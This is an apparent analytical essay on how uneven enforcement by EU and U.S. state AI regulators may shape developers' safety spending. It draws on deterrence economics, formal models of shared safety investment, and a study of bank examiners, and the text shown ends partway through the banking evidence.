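# Uneven enforcement by many regulators and its effect on AI developers' safety spending

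## The rules AI developers face and who enforces them

An AI developer that sells one model in many places answers to many regulators. If one regulator inspects often and fines heavily while another, enforcing the same rule, seldom does either, the developer might spend enough on safety to satisfy the stricter regulator everywhere, because it trains only one model. It might instead take precautions only in the stricter regulator's territory, or move its legal seat to the more lenient regulator's territory. Researchers have studied versions of this problem in data protection, banking, product approval and workplace inspection, but hardly at all in AI companies, whose regulators received most of their powers in 2026.

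Under decentralized enforcement, several authorities enforce the same or similar rules, each in its own territory or sector. This need not cause problems, since twenty-seven inspectorates with the same resources and determination would treat a company much as one large inspectorate would. Problems arise from uneven enforcement, where authorities enforcing the same or similar rules differ in how often they inspect, how often they act and how heavily they punish.

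Companies can easily confuse uneven enforcement with differing rules. California gives a developer fifteen days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives seventy-two hours, so a company that reports on day ten complies in California and breaks the law in New York, however strictly each state enforces its rule. Vague rules are a third problem. Since December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Until regulators and courts settle what counts as adequate, a provider could not be sure it complied even if a single authority handled every case. Legislators can fix differing rules by harmonizing the texts, and regulators can clear up much of the vagueness by publishing guidance, but neither step helps when an authority has no inspectors.

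Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and delay that a developer accepts to reduce the harm its models may do. Compliance spending is meant to satisfy a regulator and may or may not reduce harm. The same spending can be both, as when a developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons because a statute requires the test, then holds the model back because of the result. If the developer also pays lawyers to describe that test in three formats for three authorities, the legal fees are only compliance spending.

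It also matters whether a firm can confine a safeguard to one market. A delayed release is separable because the developer can launch in the United States in March and in Europe in June. Safety training of a single model sold worldwide is indivisible because it covers every market. The distinction matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, since a handful of companies make them and sell them nearly everywhere.

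### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission and the member states share its enforcement. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, which are finished products that use a model for a particular task, such as ranking job applicants.

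All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

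Four articles of the Act now carry the Office's powers over these models:

- Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, if the provider's information is insufficient or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
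- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, which range from ordinary compliance to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company of Alphabet's size, the percentage determines the maximum fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

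The Office has wide discretion over how to use these powers. It has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal exchanges with a provider. It can also accept a provider's commitments and make them binding, much as competition authorities do. It has promised more trust to companies that signed its voluntary Code of Practice, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, while companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. So even a single regulator plans to check some firms more closely than others, although here firms can see in advance what will get them lighter treatment. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

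The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force in late July 2026, amended the AI Act to change the division of powers between the AI Office and the member states. It gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both, and over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still oversee some of these systems, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure and those that banks or police forces provide.

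OpenAI or Anthropic answers to the AI Office throughout the EU for a chatbot it builds on its own model. A start-up that licenses the same model and turns it into a recruitment tool answers to a national authority, and so does an employer that buys the tool. This limits how far the AI Act can expose frontier developers to uneven enforcement inside Europe, because their main products have one enforcer under the Act wherever they put their European headquarters. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead has a one-stop shop, in which the national authority where a firm has its main EU establishment (the lead authority) leads cross-border cases against it.

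The Omnibus also lets the Office police these systems through on-site inspections, during which its officials can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal offices. The Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply, and it can recover the cost of its investigation from a company that broke the rules. It must publish its decisions with the company's name. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

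The legislators also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a product that other EU safety law already covers. They gave two main reasons, which were that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities were too. Slow governments thus gave every company under the rule more time, including companies in states whose authorities were ready.

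Most EU member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that the AI Act requires. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale and can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. It must also name a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems before sale. Marcelin reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 states. By 17 June the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states with both kinds of authority, twelve that had made a partial start, and six with neither, including Austria, Belgium and Greece. Germany's bill had yet to pass parliament.

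The figure of nine counts designations, and a government can name its telecoms regulator as AI supervisor without hiring anybody. Nobody has published a comparable figure for authorities that have trained staff and open cases. Later counts look better, but that may be only because they measure something different. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 30 European jurisdictions in September and found that only 6.6% lacked a defined structure. It lists Austria and Belgium among the states with a central AI supervisor, although neither had appointed one as of June.

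The enforcement structures differ as much as the timetables. Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland spread market surveillance over fifteen existing bodies. Cabas Arráiz found that about two thirds of the jurisdictions divide the work among sector regulators, as Ireland does, and counted 41 market surveillance authorities. The law firm CMS counted far more in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* because it included every body that polices the safety of some product that might contain AI, including the Hellenic Recycling Agency and an economic inspectorate on Madeira. Most of those bodies will probably never open an AI case, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how many might. Even 41 authorities could differ a lot in budget and skill.

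The EU AI Act provides some ways to keep national authorities consistent. An AI Board of member state representatives advises and coordinates but cannot give orders. If one authority takes a measure against a product and the Commission or another state's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. That procedure can correct an authority that goes too far, but it isn't triggered when an authority does nothing, which is the failure one would expect from an office without staff. Member states also write their own penalty rules within the Act's limits, and may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that national officials saw no quick solution.

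The AI Office has a clearer mandate than the national authorities but few staff. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different groups had warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus obliges the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" but does not specify an amount. It also adds to the Office's work, since the Office may now be responsible for every chatbot, agent and search assistant that a model developer sells in Europe under its own name. In the months before August, the Office and its outside evaluators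 could request access to models but not require it, and they struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

### The United States

No U.S. federal statute sets safety duties for frontier AI developers. The nearest equivalents are two state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite much of it to resemble SB 53.

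| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, after the rewrite |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
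| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws work mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report serious incidents. It may choose much of the framework's content. An attorney general can sue a developer for making a false statement or breaking a promise, but would have trouble suing one that promises little in its framework.

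From January 2027, two elected attorneys general with separate staffs will enforce the two statutes, applying similar rules to the same few companies. This will be a clear example of decentralized enforcement. Of the agencies supporting them, New York's Department of Financial Services has long supervised banks and insurers, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It is too early to tell whether this difference will affect the number of cases.

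State penalties are small next to Europe's. The largest fine the Commission could impose on Alphabet is about three thousand times New York's maximum for a repeat violation, although a state can count several violations in one case. This gap is a difference in rules rather than enforcement, because legislatures set the maximum fines. Enforcement would be uneven if authorities differed in how often they fined developers and how close those fines came to the maximum each could impose.

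State attorneys general can also enforce older, broader consumer protection statutes. Every state has one that prohibits deceptive business conduct, and most of these statutes also prohibit unfair conduct. California's allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and New York's allows up to $5,000. A court may count a separate violation for each customer, so a misleading safety claim about a chatbot with millions of users could cost its maker far more than a breach of SB 53. The fifty attorneys general who can bring such cases have very different budgets and political ambitions.

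The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and is the national model for many of these statutes. The FTC can act against a developer that misdescribes its safeguards, but it has no general power to license or test models. It usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order against the company, which faces penalties if it breaks the order. The president appoints the commissioners, so the agency's willingness to bring a given kind of case can change after an election.

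It is uncertain how long the state laws will last, because federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to look for ways to restrain them. The order cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws.

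In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft House bill that would suspend state laws related to AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On its face, that wording covers both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith expects the state patchwork to survive the midterms (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), though the new Congress might also pass a federal standard.

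In December 2026, California's law is in force and New York's takes effect within weeks. A developer setting its 2027 budget must judge how strictly each state's attorney general will enforce the law, and whether the law will still exist by the time a case reaches court. Both uncertainties lower the penalty it can expect for cutting corners on safety today.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that uneven enforcement changes safety investment depends on five premises. Together they imply that a developer with one strict and one lenient regulator will spend less on safety than a developer with two strict ones, and that both developers will favour spending that regulators can see. The best reason to doubt the first prediction is that some safety measures are indivisible. A developer that makes its only model safe enough for the strict regulator has also made it safe enough for the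 lenient one. Most of the evidence on the premises comes from other industries.

1. **Firms respond to expected penalties.** The expected penalty is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes a firm, multiplied by the cost of the punishment. Developers may also spend on safety because they fear an accident, because customers ask for it, or because their researchers would otherwise leave. The more those motives account for, the less any regulator matters, strict or lenient.

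2. **Expected penalties differ between regulators.** The ceilings certainly differ, as Alphabet's case illustrates. But a high ceiling with a tiny chance of punishment can deter less than a modest fine that arrives reliably, and AI regulators have barely begun to build the record from which a company could estimate that chance.

3. **Firms can influence which regulator they get.** Forum shopping means choosing a location, a legal form or an approval body in order to get a preferred regulator. The AI Office's exclusive competence closes the most obvious route for frontier developers. Other routes remain. A company that replaces a licensed model with its own moves its product from a national authority to the AI Office, and a company that lobbies for federal preemption is trying to remove a whole set of regulators at once.

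4. **Early cases fix expectations.** A test case is an early enforcement action from which other firms learn what the law means and whether anyone will enforce it. General deterrence is the effect of punishing one firm on the conduct of the others. If firms do learn this way, a lenient authority that happens to bring the first case could set the level of precaution for the whole industry, at least until a stricter authority brings a bigger one.

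5. **Money goes to what regulators can check.** Reading a published safety framework takes a few days. Establishing whether a model behaves as the framework promises takes access, computing power and specialists, all of which are scarce in a unit of 36 people and scarcer still in most national authorities. If developers know this, they will spend more on the document than on the behaviour it describes, and a stricter regulator that only reads documents will get more of the same.

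## How differences between regulators enter a firm's spending decision

Economists usually assume that a firm complies with a rule by buying a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the penalty the firm can expect to avoid. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). The essay assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money elsewhere, and it sets aside theories about criminal character. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment and other influences, such as what people can earn legally.

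The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a company. Let p be the chance that a regulator catches and punishes a violation, f the fine, and k the cost of a safeguard that prevents the violation. A company that cares only about its average profit buys the safeguard if

k < p × f

If the safeguard merely makes punishment less likely, p becomes the fall in that chance.

Only the product of p and f matters to such a company, so a government could halve the chance of punishment, double the fine and deter it just as well. Becker noted that this would save money, since police and courts are expensive and higher fines are not. He also noted that English-speaking countries did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few criminals but punished them severely. A lenient AI regulator is less able to compensate with higher fines. The AI Act's cap on fines, for instance,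 stays the same however rarely the AI Office catches anyone. If two regulators both fine at the legal maximum, any difference in how often they catch violations changes the expected penalty proportionally.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this arithmetic to India's data protection law, with illustrative numbers. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying. It risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage worth another billion. If the chance of a breach that the authority detects and punishes is 15%, breaking the law costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times what compliance costs. The company would comply if that chance were above 2.9%. The fine is already large enough, so compliance depends on whether the authority has the staff to raise the chance to 3%.

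### A worked example with two regulators

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion. Its model will break a safety rule unless the developer buys a $100 million safeguard, which removes the risk. Two regulators enforce the rule, each in its own market, and each can fine the developer 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion. The strict regulator detects and punishes 20% of violations, so the developer expects to lose $300 million there if it skips the safeguard. The lenient regulator detects and punishes 2%, so the expected loss there is $30 million.

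Suppose first that the safeguard is separable, meaning the developer can adopt it in one market and not the other. An example is a delay for extra testing before each launch, which costs $100 million in lost sales in each market. The developer delays in the strict regulator's market, where it would expect to lose $300 million by skipping the tests. It launches at once in the lenient regulator's market, where it would expect to lose only $30 million. If both regulators were strict, it would run the tests in both markets.

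Now suppose the safeguard is indivisible, such as safety training for a single model sold in both markets. The developer pays $100 million once and avoids $330 million in expected penalties, so it buys the training. Customers in the lenient regulator's market also get a safer model, although the expected penalties from that regulator alone would not have justified the spending.

If only the lenient regulator may act, perhaps because the law gives it sole charge of the company, the developer compares the safeguard's $100 million cost with an expected penalty of $30 million and spends nothing. This is true whether or not the safeguard is separable. The regulator would have to catch about 6.7% of violations for the developer to pay for the safeguard.

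When a strict regulator is also involved, a lenient one does no harm if the indivisible safeguard costs $100 million, but this is not true of more expensive safeguards. The table shows the most the developer would pay to remove the risk.

| Regulators | Separable safeguard | Indivisible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Two strict | $300 million in each market | $600 million |
| One strict, one lenient | $300 million in the strict market, $30 million in the lenient one | $330 million |
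| Lenient only | $30 million | $30 million |

A training method that costs $400 million can be worth buying if both of a firm's regulators are strict but not if one is lenient. If the firm doesn't buy it, neither market gets it, so the lenient regulator has lowered safety in the strict regulator's market as well as its own. This cannot happen with a separable safeguard, which the firm can adopt in one market alone. For frontier developers this may be the more important effect, because their most expensive safety work goes into the model itself.

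A developer can also sell two versions of its model, so that a safety measure that would otherwise apply everywhere applies only in the stricter market. It has no reason to do this if the safety training has no drawbacks, because training paid for in one market can be used in the other for free. But safety training can make a model refuse requests that customers would pay for. If those refusals cost $80 million in sales in the lenient market, and the training avoids only $30 million in expected penalties there, the developer would sell a less cautious version in that market as long as the extra engineering cost less than the $50 million difference.

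If a strict regulator publishes a finding against a developer, customers in the lenient regulator's market can read it too. So the more a developer fears for its reputation, the less the lenient regulator's inactivity matters to it, as long as someone investigates.

### Ten lenient regulators

Several lenient regulators might together deter violations as well as one strict regulator. Suppose ten regulators each detect 2% of violations, independently of one another. The chance that all ten miss a given violation is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 18.3%, close to the strict regulator's 20%.

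The developer's expected penalty also depends on how many regulators can fine it. Many legal systems limit how often authorities can punish a company for the same conduct, and an authority may drop a case once another has imposed a fine. The next table gives the expected penalty if each regulator can impose the full $1.5 billion fine, and if only one fine is possible. "Fully correlated" means that the ten regulators either all catch a violation or all miss it.

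| | Each regulator can fine | Only one fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $300 million | $274 million |
| Fully correlated | $300 million | $30 million |

Correlation alone doesn't change the average total fine. The developer faces a 2% chance of ten fines instead of a larger chance of one or two, and 2% of $15 billion is still $300 million. A bar on double punishment alone lowers the average only slightly, because independent regulators seldom catch the same violation. When both apply, ten regulators deter no better than one, because they all act at once and can impose only one fine. This is the only case in which the developer would not buy the $100 million safeguard.

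Real regulators fall somewhere in between. Suppose a violation becomes public 10% of the time, and each regulator then has a 20% chance of acting on it. Each still punishes 2% of violations, but the chance that at least one acts is now 8.9%, and a single fine gives an expected penalty of $134 million. The developer still buys the safeguard, but the expected penalty exceeds its cost by a much smaller margin.

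AI regulators' decisions will probably be strongly correlated. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so authorities will tend to learn of problems from the same outside evaluators, journalists and former employees. The number of authorities is therefore a poor measure of deterrence, and an extra authority with its own testing staff adds more deterrence than one that relies on the same sources as the others.

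### Uncertain standards

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what the rule requires, but under a vague rule it must guess what a court will require. In a Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that this uncertainty can make a company take too little care or too much. They returned to the subject in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

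In their model a company chooses how much risky behaviour x to engage in, such as how many trains a railway runs past dry fields without good spark arresters. The company gains B(x) and other people lose L(x). A court later sets a limit, and F(x) is the chance that x turns out to exceed it. A company over the limit pays for all the harm, so its expected profit is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the level x\* that would be best for society as a whole, the company's gain from a little more risky behaviour is

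[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. If the result is positive, the company takes too little care. If it is negative, the company takes too much.

The first term reflects the chance that the company escapes liability, so it expects to pay for only part of any extra harm it causes. The second reflects the fact that a little more care, besides reducing the harm slightly, lowers the chance that the company will have to pay for all of it. This second effect disappears if the company owes only for the harm beyond what it would have caused while complying, and uncertainty can then lead only to too little care.

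A regulator's strictness affects this balance. If a regulator examines only a share q of companies, the chance of liability falls from F to qF, and the expression becomes

[1 − qF(x\*)] L′(x\*) − qF′(x\*) L(x\*)

As q approaches zero, the incentive to be overcautious disappears and the incentive to be careless reaches its maximum. The same vague rule can therefore lead a firm to take too much care under a strict regulator and too little under a lenient one.

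Suppose the invented developer faces a fixed fine of $1.5 billion if a court finds its safeguards inadequate. Another round of testing costs $10 million and would lower the chance of that finding from 30% to 20%. If the strict regulator opens a case 20% of the time, the testing saves $30 million in expected fines, so the developer pays for it even if it prevents only $5 million of harm. If the lenient regulator opens a case 2% of the time, the testing saves only $3 million, so the developer skips it even if it would have prevented $50 million of harm.

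Uncertainty also affects how much a company would pay for clearer rules. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017) found that more uncertainty about the law or the facts hurts companies when authorities are more likely to pursue larger violations. An authority with few staff will often choose its cases this way. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for guidance or sign the EU's Code of Practice, even if neither changes how their models behave.

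### Harm greater than the firm can pay for

A penalty cannot take more from a company than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this limit can lead to too little spending on safety. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either way the person loses everything. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage.

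Frontier AI could pose this problem on a much larger scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $200 million. It would refuse to pay $500 million for a safeguard that removed the danger, even if courts were certain to hold it liable for all of the harm.

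Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes companies that cannot pay from companies that never reach court. A lenient regulator creates the second problem, and a larger fine can make up for it. The regulator that catches 2% of violations would match the one that catches 20% if it could impose ten times the fine, or $15 billion in the worked example. But a larger fine adds no deterrence for a company that cannot pay the existing one. A small developer under a lenient regulator has both problems, so raising the maximum fine might not change its behaviour.

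Some rules give a company more reason to take care when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell compared strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took less than due care. Under strict liability, a company with few enough assets takes no care, and care then rises with its assets. A company facing a negligence rule takes full care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the possible harm, because due care frees it from liability. Fines for skipping a required test have a similar advantage, since a regulator can impose them before any accident and a company can usually afford them. A $1.5 billion fine is far smaller than $2 trillion of harm, but it gives a company ample reason to run a $100 million test if the regulator is likely to notice a missing test. Preventing the worst harms therefore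 depends more on inspection before an accident than on liability after it, which makes differences between inspectorates matter more.

Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both can improve safety but can also keep out companies with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. Insurance reduces risk when insurers can see how careful a company is, and weakens the company's incentive to be careful when they cannot. In the earlier nuclear example, an insurer can check whether the plant has a safety device but may struggle to judge how well the company trains its operators. An insurer of frontier models would have to judge how well a developer trained and tested its model, which regulators also find hard to check.

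### Two models of AI safety investment

The models so far assume that a single company makes all the decisions about a product. But many AI products are made by two companies, such as a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on a licensed model, and in the EU different authorities often supervise the two. Two theoretical papers examine how rules affect the way such companies divide safety work, and they reach different conclusions about whether a weak rule can do harm.

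*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a regulator and two companies, a "generalist" that builds an AI model and a "specialist" that adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue grows with the final level of safety. Each company's costs grow with the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

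Let g be the safety level that the generalist reaches and s the final level. In the simplest version, the two companies split revenue equally, so the generalist earns s/2 − g² and the specialist earns s/2 − (s − g)². Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, which brings the product to a final safety level of 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to ensure a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the product's current level. The generalist can then invest nothing, because the specialist will make the whole investment needed to reach 0.49. This leaves the specialist a profit of 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market, and raises the generalist's profit to 0.245. Safety falls slightly. A lower minimum reduces safety further. At 0.38, the generalist again invests nothing, and safety falls by almost a quarter. With these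 numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no regulation would.

Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this kind in which both companies receive part of the revenue has some minimum that produces this effect. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the effect there too. The effect depends on the generalist moving first and knowing that the law will force the specialist to make up the shortfall. Without a minimum, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25, so a generalist that cut its own work would lose revenue.

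Rules for both companies can remove the problem. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product ends up twice as safe as without regulation, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both would have liked to promise this much investment from the start, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise until the law required it.

"Weak" in the paper's title means a low minimum, and companies in the paper's model obey it. Uneven enforcement could still lead to the same result under a law that covers both companies, such as the EU's AI Act. If the AI Office rarely checked the AI models while national authorities checked the products, the Act would in practice work like a rule for specialists only.

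The generalist could leave all the safety work to specialists only if the national authorities were fairly strict. In the example with a minimum of 0.49, a specialist that gets no help from the generalist loses 0.058 in profit by obeying, nearly a quarter of its revenue. If its expected penalty is smaller than that, it will ignore the rule unless the generalist does enough of the safety work to make obeying worthwhile.

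In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about minimum standards. In the paper's model, one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much safety data to train on, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much further safety training to do before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through fines and lost reputation. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

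Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little by the same standard, because its safety work benefits every firm but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the firms never lowers safety. A minimum below the level they would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one raises investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The decisive difference seems to be that in Tsoy's model the firms top up the provider's work to the level that suits them, whether or not a law requires it. A weak minimum therefore gives the provider no new way to shift work onto them.

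Which model fits better depends on the risk. A travel agency can probably correct bad advice about bookings with its own data. It is less likely to remove an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and might never think to look for that ability. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the paper's reassuring result about weak standards does not apply to the risks that frontier regulation mainly targets.

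Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, meaning that audits and fines make every company meet the standard. Without that assumption, a firm would compare the cost of meeting the standard with the expected penalty for missing it, as in Becker's model. Going slightly beyond the most profitable level of safety costs a firm almost nothing, so even a lenient regulator could enforce a modest standard. Each further increase in safety costs more than the last, so only a strict regulator could enforce an ambitious one. If a strict and a lenient regulator adopted the same standard, they would therefore get different levels of safety when it was ambitious, but might get nearly the same level when it was modest.

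Fining firms more often for accidents would increase their safety data less than proportionally. In Tsoy's formula, the amount of safety data a firm wants grows with the cost of an accident raised to the power 1/(1 + β), where β measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. If β is 1 and fines are the only cost of an accident, a firm wants about 3.2 times as much safety data under a regulator that fines ten times as often. The difference is much smaller if lost reputation makes up most of the cost.

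An extension of the model, in which firms face different accident costs, shows how uneven enforcement would affect the provider. If all the firms still do some safety training of their own, the provider's investment does not depend on their accident costs. Strict and lenient regulators would then change only the training each firm adds for itself, which is a separable measure. If the provider does so much safety training that the firms add none, its investment depends on the sum of their accident costs, weighted by how much business each firm does. Because the provider's work is indivisible, a lenient regulator in one large market would then lower safety for customers everywhere, much as in the worked example with the $400 million training method.

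Imperfect enforcement also lets companies influence their own chance of punishment. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how much to reduce harm and, separately, how easy its system is to audit, and a customer that chooses how closely to monitor the system. In the model, the regulator can act only if these choices, or an independent audit, produce usable evidence. A vendor could therefore lower its expected penalty by keeping poor records, without making its system safer. This would work less well against a regulator with its own auditors than against one that relies on reports from the vendor and its customers.

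Which company a regulator can reach may also matter. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nobody's investment, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. Pommey (2026) shows that the division of penalties can matter when those responsible cannot pay in full. For example, a national authority might fine a start-up more than the start-up owns for a fault in a model it licensed. The start-up would go bankrupt, and the unpaid part of the fine would give the model's developer no reason to spend more on safety.

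## The same rules under strict and lenient regulators

In the models, a firm takes less care under a lenient regulator than under a strict one, even when both enforce the same rule. This prediction is hard to check because strict and lenient regulators usually oversee different firms. A regulator that reports few problems may be lenient or may oversee careful firms. Some firms also choose their regulator, and a firm that plans to take risks has a reason to choose a lenient one. Researchers have found ways around this difficulty for small American banks, investment advisers, and websites that track their visitors, but nobody has run a comparable test on AI developers.

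### Banks with two examiners

In the United States, a bank chartered by a state rather than the federal government answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Congress encouraged this rotation in the Riegle Act of 1994 to spare banks two examinations in the same year.

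Each examination ends with a rating, known as CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Both sets of examiners use the same scale. A bad rating can raise the price of a bank's deposit insurance and block a merger or a new branch.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) used the rotation to compare federal and state supervisors, with data from about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. It compares each bank with itself, so it doesn't matter whether weaker banks tend to choose state charters. Because the schedule is fixed, a bank also cannot switch to the more lenient examiner when its loans go bad. Any one bank might happen to deteriorate just before a federal examination, but thousands of banks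 on different schedules would not do so systematically. A consistent difference between federal and state examinations must therefore come from the supervisors, or from how banks respond to them.

Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did. Because ratings seldom change, even this small gap is about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and state examiners 38%, a ratio of about 1.6, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as almost twice as many. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which signals at least moderate concern, the ratio was 2.2. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

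The banks' accounts changed too. The table compares the periods after federal examinations with the periods after state ones.

| Measure | Average | Change under federal supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Loans at least 90 days late or no longer earning interest | 1.16% of loans | +0.038 points |
| Loans at least 30 days late or no longer earning interest | 2.66% of loans | +0.044 points |
| Capital relative to risk-weighted assets | 16.1% | +0.066 points |
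| Return on assets | 0.96% | −0.017 points |
| Loan growth | 2.96% | No significant change |

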